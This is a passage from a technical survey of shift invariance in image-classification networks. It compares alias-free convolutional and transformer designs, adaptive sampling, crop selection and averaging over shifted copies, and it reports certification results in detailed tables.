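| Also upsampling around each activation | 81.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Adaptive sampling, for comparison | 82.1 | 99.998 | 93.2 |

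The table helps show how much of the remaining sensitivity comes from nonlinearities, which the BlurPool experiments left open. The ordinary network changed its answer for 5.2% of whole-pixel shifts. With ideal filters before every stride and an improved normalization, it still did so for 3.0%. These remaining changes, more than half of the original number, disappeared only when upsampling stopped the activations from aliasing. The share attributed to each modification depends on the order of the modifications, but this last one did not alter the strides.

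Accuracy fell by 1.1 points overall. The ideal filter caused the largest drop at first, because ConvNeXt has no activation before its first stride, so a filter there blurs the photograph. Adding an activation before the filter recovered most of the loss. Michaeli and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to normalization. ConvNeXt divides the features at each pixel by their own spread, a nonlinear operation, while the alias-free version divides by a single number for the whole layer.

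Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the kind of shift. The next table gives the share of images that each network classifies correctly at every circular shift in a set. The fractional set contains shifts of up to one pixel in steps such as 1/12 or 3/7.

| Network | Unshifted | All whole-pixel shifts | All half-pixel steps | Fractional set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.1 | 76.6 | 73.7 | 77.8 |
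| Adaptive sampling | 82.1 | 82.1 | 79.7 | 76.3 |
| Alias-free | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

Adaptive sampling is the best choice if only whole-pixel shifts occur, but it does worse than the unmodified network on the fractional set. Its score for half-pixel steps overstates its robustness to fractional shifts. Shifts with the same half-pixel offsets differ by a whole number of pixels, so adaptive sampling can give at most four different outputs per image on that grid, however many shifts the test includes.

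Fractional shifts also did not reduce the alias-free network's accuracy on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. For networks without built-in invariance, the relative loss of accuracy grew with the severity of the corruption, from 5% to as much as 23%. The paper's text attributes these two figures to the alias-free network, but this must be a slip, because the caption beside them gives the opposite result.

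### Vision transformers

Transformers pose an additional problem because the softmax in their attention layers is not equivariant to fractional shifts. These layers compute a weight for every pair of tokens, pass the weights through a softmax across positions, and mix the tokens accordingly. Earlier shift-equivariant transformers applied adaptive sampling to the tokens, which protects them only against circular shifts by whole pixels. Shifman and Weiss list two of these, one with 79.9% ImageNet accuracy and 99.98% consistency, and the other with 77.5% accuracy and 100% consistency.

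In October 2025, Michaeli and Soudry presented an alias-free transformer built on XCiT, an existing design that mixes features instead of tokens. Its attention belongs to a family that they write as

output = Q · f(KᵀV),

where Q, K and V are three sets of feature maps that the layer computes from the tokens, and f can be any function. An entry of KᵀV multiplies one map from K with one from V, position by position, and adds up the products. If both maps shift together, the sum stays the same. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 give 4 + 10 + 18 = 32, and the shifted rows 3, 1, 2 and 6, 4, 5 give 18 + 4 + 10 = 32. The Fourier transform extends this to fractional shifts. The weights f(KᵀV) are therefore invariant, and the output, a mixture of the maps in Q with fixed weights, moves with the image.

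The other layers needed changes like those in ConvNeXt. A single filter strong enough for the patches' stride of 16 would erase most detail, so the network shrinks the image in several filtered steps. It also has no positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in a transformer. Removing it from the ordinary XCiT-Nano, the smaller of the two models tested, raised accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%.

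The polynomial activation lowered XCiT-Nano's accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%, so Michaeli and Soudry returned to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, with upsampling before it and a filter after it. GELU also produces frequencies with no upper limit, so some aliasing remains and the model is only approximately invariant, as the table shows. "Worst" again means correct at every shift in a set. The sets here contain circular shifts in each direction of up to six pixels in whole-pixel steps and up to three pixels in half-pixel steps.

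| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst, whole pixels | Worst, half-pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, ordinary | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| Nano, adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 100 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Small, ordinary | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Small, adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
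| Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The alias-free models give up the exact guarantee of shift invariance with little practical loss. Their accuracy is within 0.2 points of the ordinary models', and their predictions hardly change under half-pixel shifts. Adaptive sampling removes only about 30 to 40% of the prediction changes under the same shifts.

In the same paper's small-data tests, the larger alias-free model was less accurate than the ordinary one when both were trained from scratch, by 0.7 to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs. After pretraining on ImageNet, it was slightly more accurate on all three. These results suggest that built-in invariance does not help most when training data are scarce.

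### When the edges do not join

All of these proofs assume circular shifts, which are sometimes realistic. Turning a camera shifts a 360-degree panorama circularly, and when an object moves across a uniform background, as in many retinal scans, a circular shift looks the same as an ordinary one.

No architecture can guarantee a constant answer when a crop of an ordinary photograph moves, because the strip that leaves the frame may contain the object. The network can also fail for reasons unrelated to lost content. Suppose the row from the first table comes from a crop, and the crop moves by two pixels so that a 5 and a 0 enter on the left. The row becomes 5, 0, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, 1. The squares at the even positions now add up to 38 and those at the odd positions to 18. The one bright pixel at the edge therefore makes adaptive sampling switch to the even positions, and the layer passes on 5,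 3, 0, 2 instead of a shifted copy of 1, 4, 1, 2.

Chaman and Dokmanić tested this on CIFAR-10 with zero padding. They added three black pixels around every side of each image and cropped a 32 × 32 window at a random position. The table gives the percentage consistency of networks trained without shifts.

| Network | Ordinary | Strongest blur | Adaptive sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 94.1 |
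| ResNet-56 | 91.4 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.8 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.4 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 96.0 |

With circular shifts, adaptive sampling scored 100% for ResNet-18, against 98.2% for blur. With the non-circular shifts in this test, adaptive sampling loses most of its practical advantage despite its proven invariance. The two methods are about equal, and combining them works better than using either alone. The test is severe, though, since three pixels are 9% of the width of a CIFAR image.

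The alias-free networks did better when their assumptions did not hold. Michaeli and colleagues moved the ImageNet crop window by up to ten pixels in each direction and counted the images that a network classified correctly at every position. The alias-free ConvNeXt scored 2.9 points higher than the ordinary one, which also had circular padding, and 2 points higher than the one with adaptive sampling. It had no such lead when the window could move by only one pixel, because its lower accuracy on unshifted images then outweighed its greater stability. In another test, they placed the image in a black frame and shifted it with bilinear interpolation rather than the ideal interpolation that the proof assumes. The alias-free network led by more than four points on the finest grid of shifts.

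In tests by Michaeli and Soudry, the alias-free transformer also outperformed the other models under both crop shifts and bilinear shifts. A plain vision transformer degraded most under crop shifts but performed surprisingly well under bilinear shifts. Bilinear interpolation blurs the image slightly, so the two tests also differ in how much fine detail remains.

Shifman and Weiss independently evaluated the alias-free ConvNeXt with the same crop shifts and retrieval test they used for the large pretrained models. The table gives the percentage of images for which no allowed shift changed the output.

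| Network | Class, one pixel | Match, one pixel | Class, nine pixels | Match, nine pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 89.8 | 59.2 | 75.2 | 21.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 94.4 | 65.6 | 85.7 | 29.1 |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt-T | 97.3 | 89.8 | 87.7 | 55.0 |

For one-pixel shifts, the alias-free design removes about three quarters of ConvNeXt-T's failures, in both class and best match. It is also more stable than the much larger ConvNeXt-L, especially in its features. So most of its protection against circular shifts remains when the camera turns slightly. For shifts of up to nine pixels, where more of the picture is new, it removes about half of the class failures and a smaller share of the best-match failures.

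The remaining failures come from the edges of the image, though probably not only from the strip of new pixels that enters when the crop shifts. Circular padding joins the left edge of the photograph to the right edge, and each shift of the crop changes the seam between them. The ideal filters and the layer-wide normalization then spread any change across the whole feature map. Shifman and Weiss address this by choosing a crop before the network runs, which avoids changing the architecture.

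### How accurate is the alias-free network?

Shifman and Weiss give two accuracies for the alias-free ConvNeXt, 74.9% and 82.1%, and neither matches the 81.0% that Michaeli and colleagues originally reported on the ImageNet validation set. Shifman and Weiss took the higher figure from the literature for a comparison of circular methods. It seems to come from the wrong row of a table, because Michaeli and colleagues report 82.11% for adaptive sampling.

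The lower figure is a new measurement on 1,000 images. A random sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a six-point gap. Part of the gap must come from the choice of images or the way of testing, because the ordinary ConvNeXt-T also scored about four points below its published 82.1% on that test. The original comparison is the better source for how much accuracy the alias-free design loses. With the same training, the ordinary network scored 82.1% and the alias-free version 81.0%.

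### Computation

Adaptive sampling adds little computation compared with removing aliasing. It computes features at all positions and compares their norms, which raised ResNet-18's time per image from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds. Alias-free networks enlarge and shrink their feature maps around almost every activation. The table combines measurements by Michaeli and colleagues for ConvNeXt and by Michaeli and Soudry for the larger XCiT, both trained on eight GPUs.

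| Version | ConvNeXt, training (hours) | ConvNeXt, time per image (ms) | XCiT, training (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84 | 1.39 | 69 |
| Adaptive sampling | 93 | 1.56 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 418 | 9.16 | 487 |

Alias-free training took five times as long for ConvNeXt and seven times as long for XCiT. Better software could reduce the training time. An earlier image generator with similar activations trained ten times faster after its developers merged the steps into one program for the graphics processor. The networks hardly grow, since the polynomial's few coefficients are the only additional weights.

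### Robustness to other disturbances

Shift invariance can also make a network more vulnerable to attacks that change pixel values by tiny amounts, and tests with shifted images cannot detect this. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) studies such attacks. Its simplest case has two classes, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background.

Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1, in an image of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. To give a dot the same score at every position, it must use equal weights, so its score depends only on the sum of the pixels, which is 1 for the white dot. Subtracting 1/1,024 from every pixel brings the sum to 0, the boundary between the classes. The size of this change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, is 1/32. If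 the dot always appears at one known pixel, a classifier without invariance can put all its weight on that pixel, and an attacker then needs a change of size 1, 32 times as large.

A shift-invariant classifier can avoid this weakness. For example, it could add the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and output "white" if the sum is positive. This rule ignores position, and an attacker needs a change of about 0.71 to reach its boundary. But the rule is not linear, and Singla and colleagues use results about infinitely wide networks to prove that trained shift-invariant networks arrive at a linear boundary in the example with dots. They also report that shift invariance reduces robustness to such attacks with real images and realistic architectures.

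The result is a reason for caution with any of these designs. However, photographs differ in far more than average brightness, and the position-bound classifier in the example fails as soon as the dot moves. Michaeli and colleagues mention the finding but do not test it. Their attacks, and those on the alias-free transformer, only move the image, so anyone who also needs protection against altered pixels would have to measure it separately.

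## Changing inference: choosing a crop or averaging over shifts

Blur layers, adaptive sampling and alias-free activations all require training a new network, which few users can afford for a model the size of DINOv2. A user can instead leave the network unchanged and either choose which part of the image it receives or run it on several shifted copies of the image and combine the results.

### Cutting out the same crop every time

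Two images that differ by a one-pixel shift share nearly all their content. If a program crops the same region of the scene from both, the network receives identical pixels and gives identical output. Shifman and Weiss based their algorithm, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, on this idea.

An image of n × n pixels contains (n − k + 1)² crops of k × k pixels. The program computes a score for each crop from that crop's pixels alone. It then discards crops at the edge of the grid of scores and any crop that does not score higher than all eight of its neighbours. It passes the highest-scoring of the remaining local maxima to the network.

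The table shows a one-dimensional version, with rows of eight pixels and crops of three. The score is the last digit of 3a + 7b + 2c, where a, b and c are the crop's pixels.

| | Original | Moved by one pixel | Moved by two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 3, 8, 1, 6, 2, 7, 4, 9 | 8, 1, 6, 2, 7, 4, 9, 5 | 1, 6, 2, 7, 4, 9, 5, 0 |
| Scores of the six crops | 7, 3, 9, 6, 3, 7 | 3, 9, 6, 3, 7, 5 | 9, 6, 3, 7, 5, 2 |
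| Crop passed to the network | 1, 6, 2 | 1, 6, 2 | 7, 4, 9 |

The program chooses the crop 1, 6, 2 in the first two rows. In the third row, that crop lies at the edge, so the program discards it and chooses another.

The score in this example is unrelated to what the picture shows, which is fine because the same crop only has to be chosen in both images. Shifman and Weiss's first scoring function is equally arbitrary. It multiplies the crop by a fixed filter of random numbers, adds up the results and takes the remainder after a division (a modulo operation).

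Their second function uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which has a positive centre and a negative ring and responds to blobs. The filter starts 50 pixels wide and shrinks to 20 or 9 if there is no local maximum away from the edge. Its scores vary smoothly, so the local-maximum rule is essential. Without it, a score that rises towards the edge would peak at the outermost crop, and a shift could bring a higher-scoring crop into view.

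### Counting the shared crops

Let m = n − k + 1 be the number of crop positions along one axis, and suppose an opponent can shift the image by up to Δ pixels in each direction. The unshifted image contains the crops at positions 1 to m. Across all allowed shifts, the images contain the m + 2Δ crops at positions 1 − Δ to m + Δ, but only the m − 2Δ crops at positions 1 + Δ to m − Δ appear in every image.

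If the best of all (m + 2Δ)² crops is one of the (m − 2Δ)² shared ones, it wins in every image and the opponent fails. If the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere, this gives a lower bound on worst-case shift robustness:

W ≥ ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

With n = 224 and k = 140, there are 85 positions along each axis. The bound is (83/87)² ≈ 91% for one-pixel shifts and (67/103)² ≈ 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels. Shifman and Weiss derive bounds of 95% and 65% for consistency, which compares only two images at a time.

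The count includes crops at the edge of each image, which the algorithm discards, but correcting for this lowers the one-pixel bound only from 91.0% to 90.8%. The assumption that the best crop is equally likely to be anywhere matters more, and a Mexican-hat filter does not meet it exactly because it responds most strongly to blobs. The bound also applies to the share of images, so it does not guarantee the result for any particular photograph.

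Smaller crops give a stronger bound, as the formula shows for a 224 × 224 image:

| Crop size | Bound, one pixel | Bound, nine pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.8% | 56.0% |
| 140 | 91.0% | 42.3% |
| 180 | 83.7% | 18.4% |
| 200 | 72.6% | 2.7% |

But a smaller crop shows the network less of the image. A 140 × 140 crop covers 39% of it, and DINOv2's accuracy rises with crop size. Shifman and Weiss found that crops from the centre were only slightly better than random ones, which explains why choosing the crop by a meaningless score reduces accuracy so little.

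They expect no loss of accuracy if the program selects a 224 × 224 crop from a 256 × 256 image, since classifiers normally receive crops of that size. The bound would then be 78% for one pixel and 9% for nine.

### Results with pretrained networks

Shifman and Weiss applied the method to four networks without retraining them, using 140 × 140 crops and the same 1,000 photographs as in their other tests. Each cell gives the percentage without and with crop selection, using the random filter. "Match" again refers to the retrieval test.

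| Network | Accuracy | Match, worst one-pixel shift | Class, worst one-pixel shift | Class, worst nine-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 → 73.3 | 59.2 → 93.5 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 75.2 → 82.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 → 78.1 | 65.6 → 94.5 | 94.4 → 98.3 | 85.7 → 86.2 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 → 67.8 | 57.0 → 95.2 | 85.4 → 97.9 | 65.3 → 83.8 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 → 82.7 | 62.4 → 94.7 | 93.5 → 98.7 | 84.2 → 89.9 |

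With the Mexican-hat filter, DINOv2 kept the same match for 95.1% of images at an accuracy of 82.4%, so using a filter that detects blobs made little difference. A random one-pixel shift changed its label 0.5% of the time, down from 2.4%. On Places365 scene photographs, its match robustness rose from 74.9% to nearly 97%, while accuracy fell by 1 to 3.5 points.

Both ConvNeXt models lost about five points of accuracy, although Shifman and Weiss call the loss negligible for any base network. DINOv2 may do better because it was trained to match crops of very different sizes.

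The results for one-pixel shifts exceed the 91% bound because a network can give the same output for two different crops. If DINOv2's crop changed for the other 9% of images, the match changed for about 60% of those images and the label for about 15%.

When the selected crop changes, the new one may lie dozens of pixels away, so the network's input shifts much farther than the original image did. This probably explains why the method did so little to stabilize ConvNeXt-L's label under nine-pixel shifts, where the bound allows the crop to change for more than half of the images.

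Crop selection on an ordinary ConvNeXt-T gave a more stable match at one pixel than the alias-free ConvNeXt-T did (93.5% against 89.8%), and similar label robustness. At nine pixels, the alias-free network's label was more stable (87.7% against 82.6%) and its accuracy on these photographs was slightly higher, but it requires extra training.

*What DINO saw* instead replaces DINOv2's positional encoding with one that depends on the distance between patches and treats opposite edges as joined. With the new encoding, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.769 both with and without a circular shift. However, the original DINOv2 lost only 0.002 in this test, so there was little room for improvement.

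### Circular shifts and the limits of crop selection

Crop selection is guaranteed to choose the same crop from every circularly shifted copy of an image, unless two different crops tie for the highest score. The program lets crops wrap around the edges, so every shifted copy contains the same n² crops, whatever the crop size.

On the full ImageNet validation set, DINOv2 reached 83.9% accuracy and 100% consistency with this version, compared with 84.1% accuracy without it. That accuracy is higher than any of the shift-invariant architectures achieved, mostly because DINOv2 is a far larger network trained on far more data. The chosen crop can also contain a seam where the bottom of the picture meets the top.

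The method has no guarantee for fractional shifts, because a half-pixel shift changes the pixel values and therefore the scores. Shifman and Weiss suggest enlarging the image before choosing the crop, so that a half-pixel shift becomes a whole-pixel shift, but they leave this for future work. They also propose training the scoring filter to choose the same crop for an image and its shifted copy, which might help with larger shifts.

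Sensor noise could also change which crop is chosen. The tests moved a window over a stored photograph, so shared crops had exactly the same pixel values. Two frames from a real camera also differ slightly in every pixel. After a modulo operation, a tiny difference can turn the highest score into the lowest, so the random filter might choose unrelated crops. The Mexican-hat filter averages over a wide area and should be much less sensitive to noise.

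### Averaging over shifted copies

Crop selection gives the network one view of the image. Averaging runs the network on many views and takes the mean of its outputs. Let g(d) be the probability of a class when the image has moved by d pixels along one axis, and average over K neighbouring positions:

A(d) = [g(d) + g(d + 1) + … + g(d + K − 1)] / K.

Moving the image by one more pixel removes the first term and adds a new one at the end, so

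A(d + 1) − A(d) = [g(d + K) − g(d)] / K.

If an ordinary CNN uses circular padding and has a total stride of N, and the side of the image is a multiple of N, its output depends only on the shift modulo N. That is, g(d + N) = g(d), so averaging over K = N positions gives the same result for every shift. In Zhang's row of eight numbers, N is 2 and the pooled means for the two shifts are 1/2 and 1, so the average is 3/4 wherever the row starts.

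For a total stride of N, an image needs N² positions, or 1,024 when N is 32. Zhang gives the same number for trying every shift of a 32 × 32 image. His VGG processed a batch of 100 such images in about 10 milliseconds, so 1,024 passes over the batch would take about 10 seconds. He concludes that, with enough computing power, "brute-force computation solves shift-invariance."

A network with zero padding is not periodic in this way, so exact invariance requires averaging over all n² circular shifts of an n × n image, or 50,176 passes for a 224 × 224 image. That average is invariant for any network, including a vision transformer.

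Much of this computation is redundant because neighbouring shifts share most of their intermediate results. If the network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, replacing its strides with dilation gives the same result as averaging its scores before the softmax over all N² shifts. In Zhang's VGG, dilation multiplies the computation by at most 256 instead of 1,024.

### Partial averages

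Averaging over fewer shifts can still help. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so by the formula above, a one-pixel shift along one axis changes the average by at most 1/K. With 8 × 8 = 64 copies, this limit is 12.5 percentage points, so the label can change only if the top two classes are within 25 points of each other. The actual change is usually much smaller, because g(d + K) and g(d) tend to be similar.

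A 256 × 256 picture contains 1,089 standard 224 × 224 crops, arranged in 33 rows and 33 columns. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel replaces only one column of crops. A class's probability averaged over all the crops therefore changes by at most 1/33, or about 3 percentage points, for any photograph and any network. Computing this average takes 1,089 passes through the network.

In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) took a majority vote over 1,000 random shifts, using standard networks without further training. For each test image, they also drew 100 random shifts and kept the one with the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues had earlier tried majority voting with shifts and rotations.

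| Dataset | Largest shift (pixels) | Accuracy, unshifted | Single pass, shifted | Vote, shifted | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4 | 99% | 3% | 53% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 91% | 44% | 79% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 76% | 65% | 75% | 6.7 |

On ImageNet, the vote recovered nearly all the accuracy that the single pass had lost. But Fischer and colleagues tested both classifiers on the same shifted images, which were apparently chosen to mislead the single pass. Shifts chosen to mislead the vote might reduce its accuracy further. Shifting the images took most of the time, since all 1,000 copies fit into one batch.

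Drawing new random shifts for each image adds a source of instability. When two classes each get about half the votes, each class's share has a standard error of 16 percentage points with 10 shifted copies and 1.6 points with 1,000, so the same image can receive different labels on two runs. Using a fixed set of shifts avoids this variation between runs.

### Certifying individual images

A certificate proves that no shift in a given set changes the output for a particular image. For whole-pixel shifts, a program can try them all. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduces VeriVis, a tool that does this for shifts and eleven other changes. It needs only a system's outputs, so it also works on commercial image-recognition services.

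Shifts of up to nine pixels in each direction require 19² = 361 passes, and all shifts within a distance of 100 pixels require about 31,400. VeriVis rounds fractional shifts to whole pixels, so its certificates do not cover interpolated shifts. It also does not make the network it checks more stable.

Randomized smoothing does both. The smoothed classifier draws shifts from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ pixels and returns the most frequent class. If that class has a share of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the answer stays the same for all shifts shorter than

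r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1 these points are 1.28 and −1.28, so r = 1.28σ, or about 26 pixels when σ is 20. As with averaging, a shift of the image merely moves the distribution of sampled positions, and the old and new distributions largely overlap. A program has to estimate the shares from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

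The proof requires that two shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum. Interpolation breaks this rule. If each half-pixel shift replaces a value with the mean of itself and its left neighbour, the row 0, 4, 0, 0 becomes 0, 2, 2, 0 and then 0, 1, 2, 1, while a single whole-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 4, 0. Fischer and colleagues therefore compute a limit on the interpolation error and add a second smoothing step with pixel noise to account for it. On MNIST, they certified correct answers for 82% of digits under shifts of up to two pixels, taking about 80 seconds per digit. Their ImageNet results for shifts are not certified.

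Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, avoided interpolation by certifying only whole-pixel shifts, and filled the gap at the edge with mirrored pixels. They first trained or fine-tuned their networks on shifted images with a consistency penalty. On 500 ImageNet photographs, they report certified correct answers for 50.0% under all shifts within 100 pixels, compared with 43.2% for enumeration with VeriVis. Each certificate used 100,000 samples, more than the 31,400 passes that enumeration would take, so the advantage is a more stable vote, not less computation. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports a similar 49% for shifts of up to 56 pixels along each axis.

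The proof requires that one shift followed by another equal a single shift by their sum. It works for circular shifts, which lose no pixels. Li and colleagues state that shifts with mirrored edges also meet this requirement, but with the usual kind of mirroring they do not. Moving the row 1, 2, 3, 4 to the right by one pixel pushes out the 4, and moving it back cannot restore it. The published percentages are therefore safest to read as applying to circular shifts. For a crop shift, a certificate also has to cover the strip that enters the frame, which a program can check only if it has the wider image.
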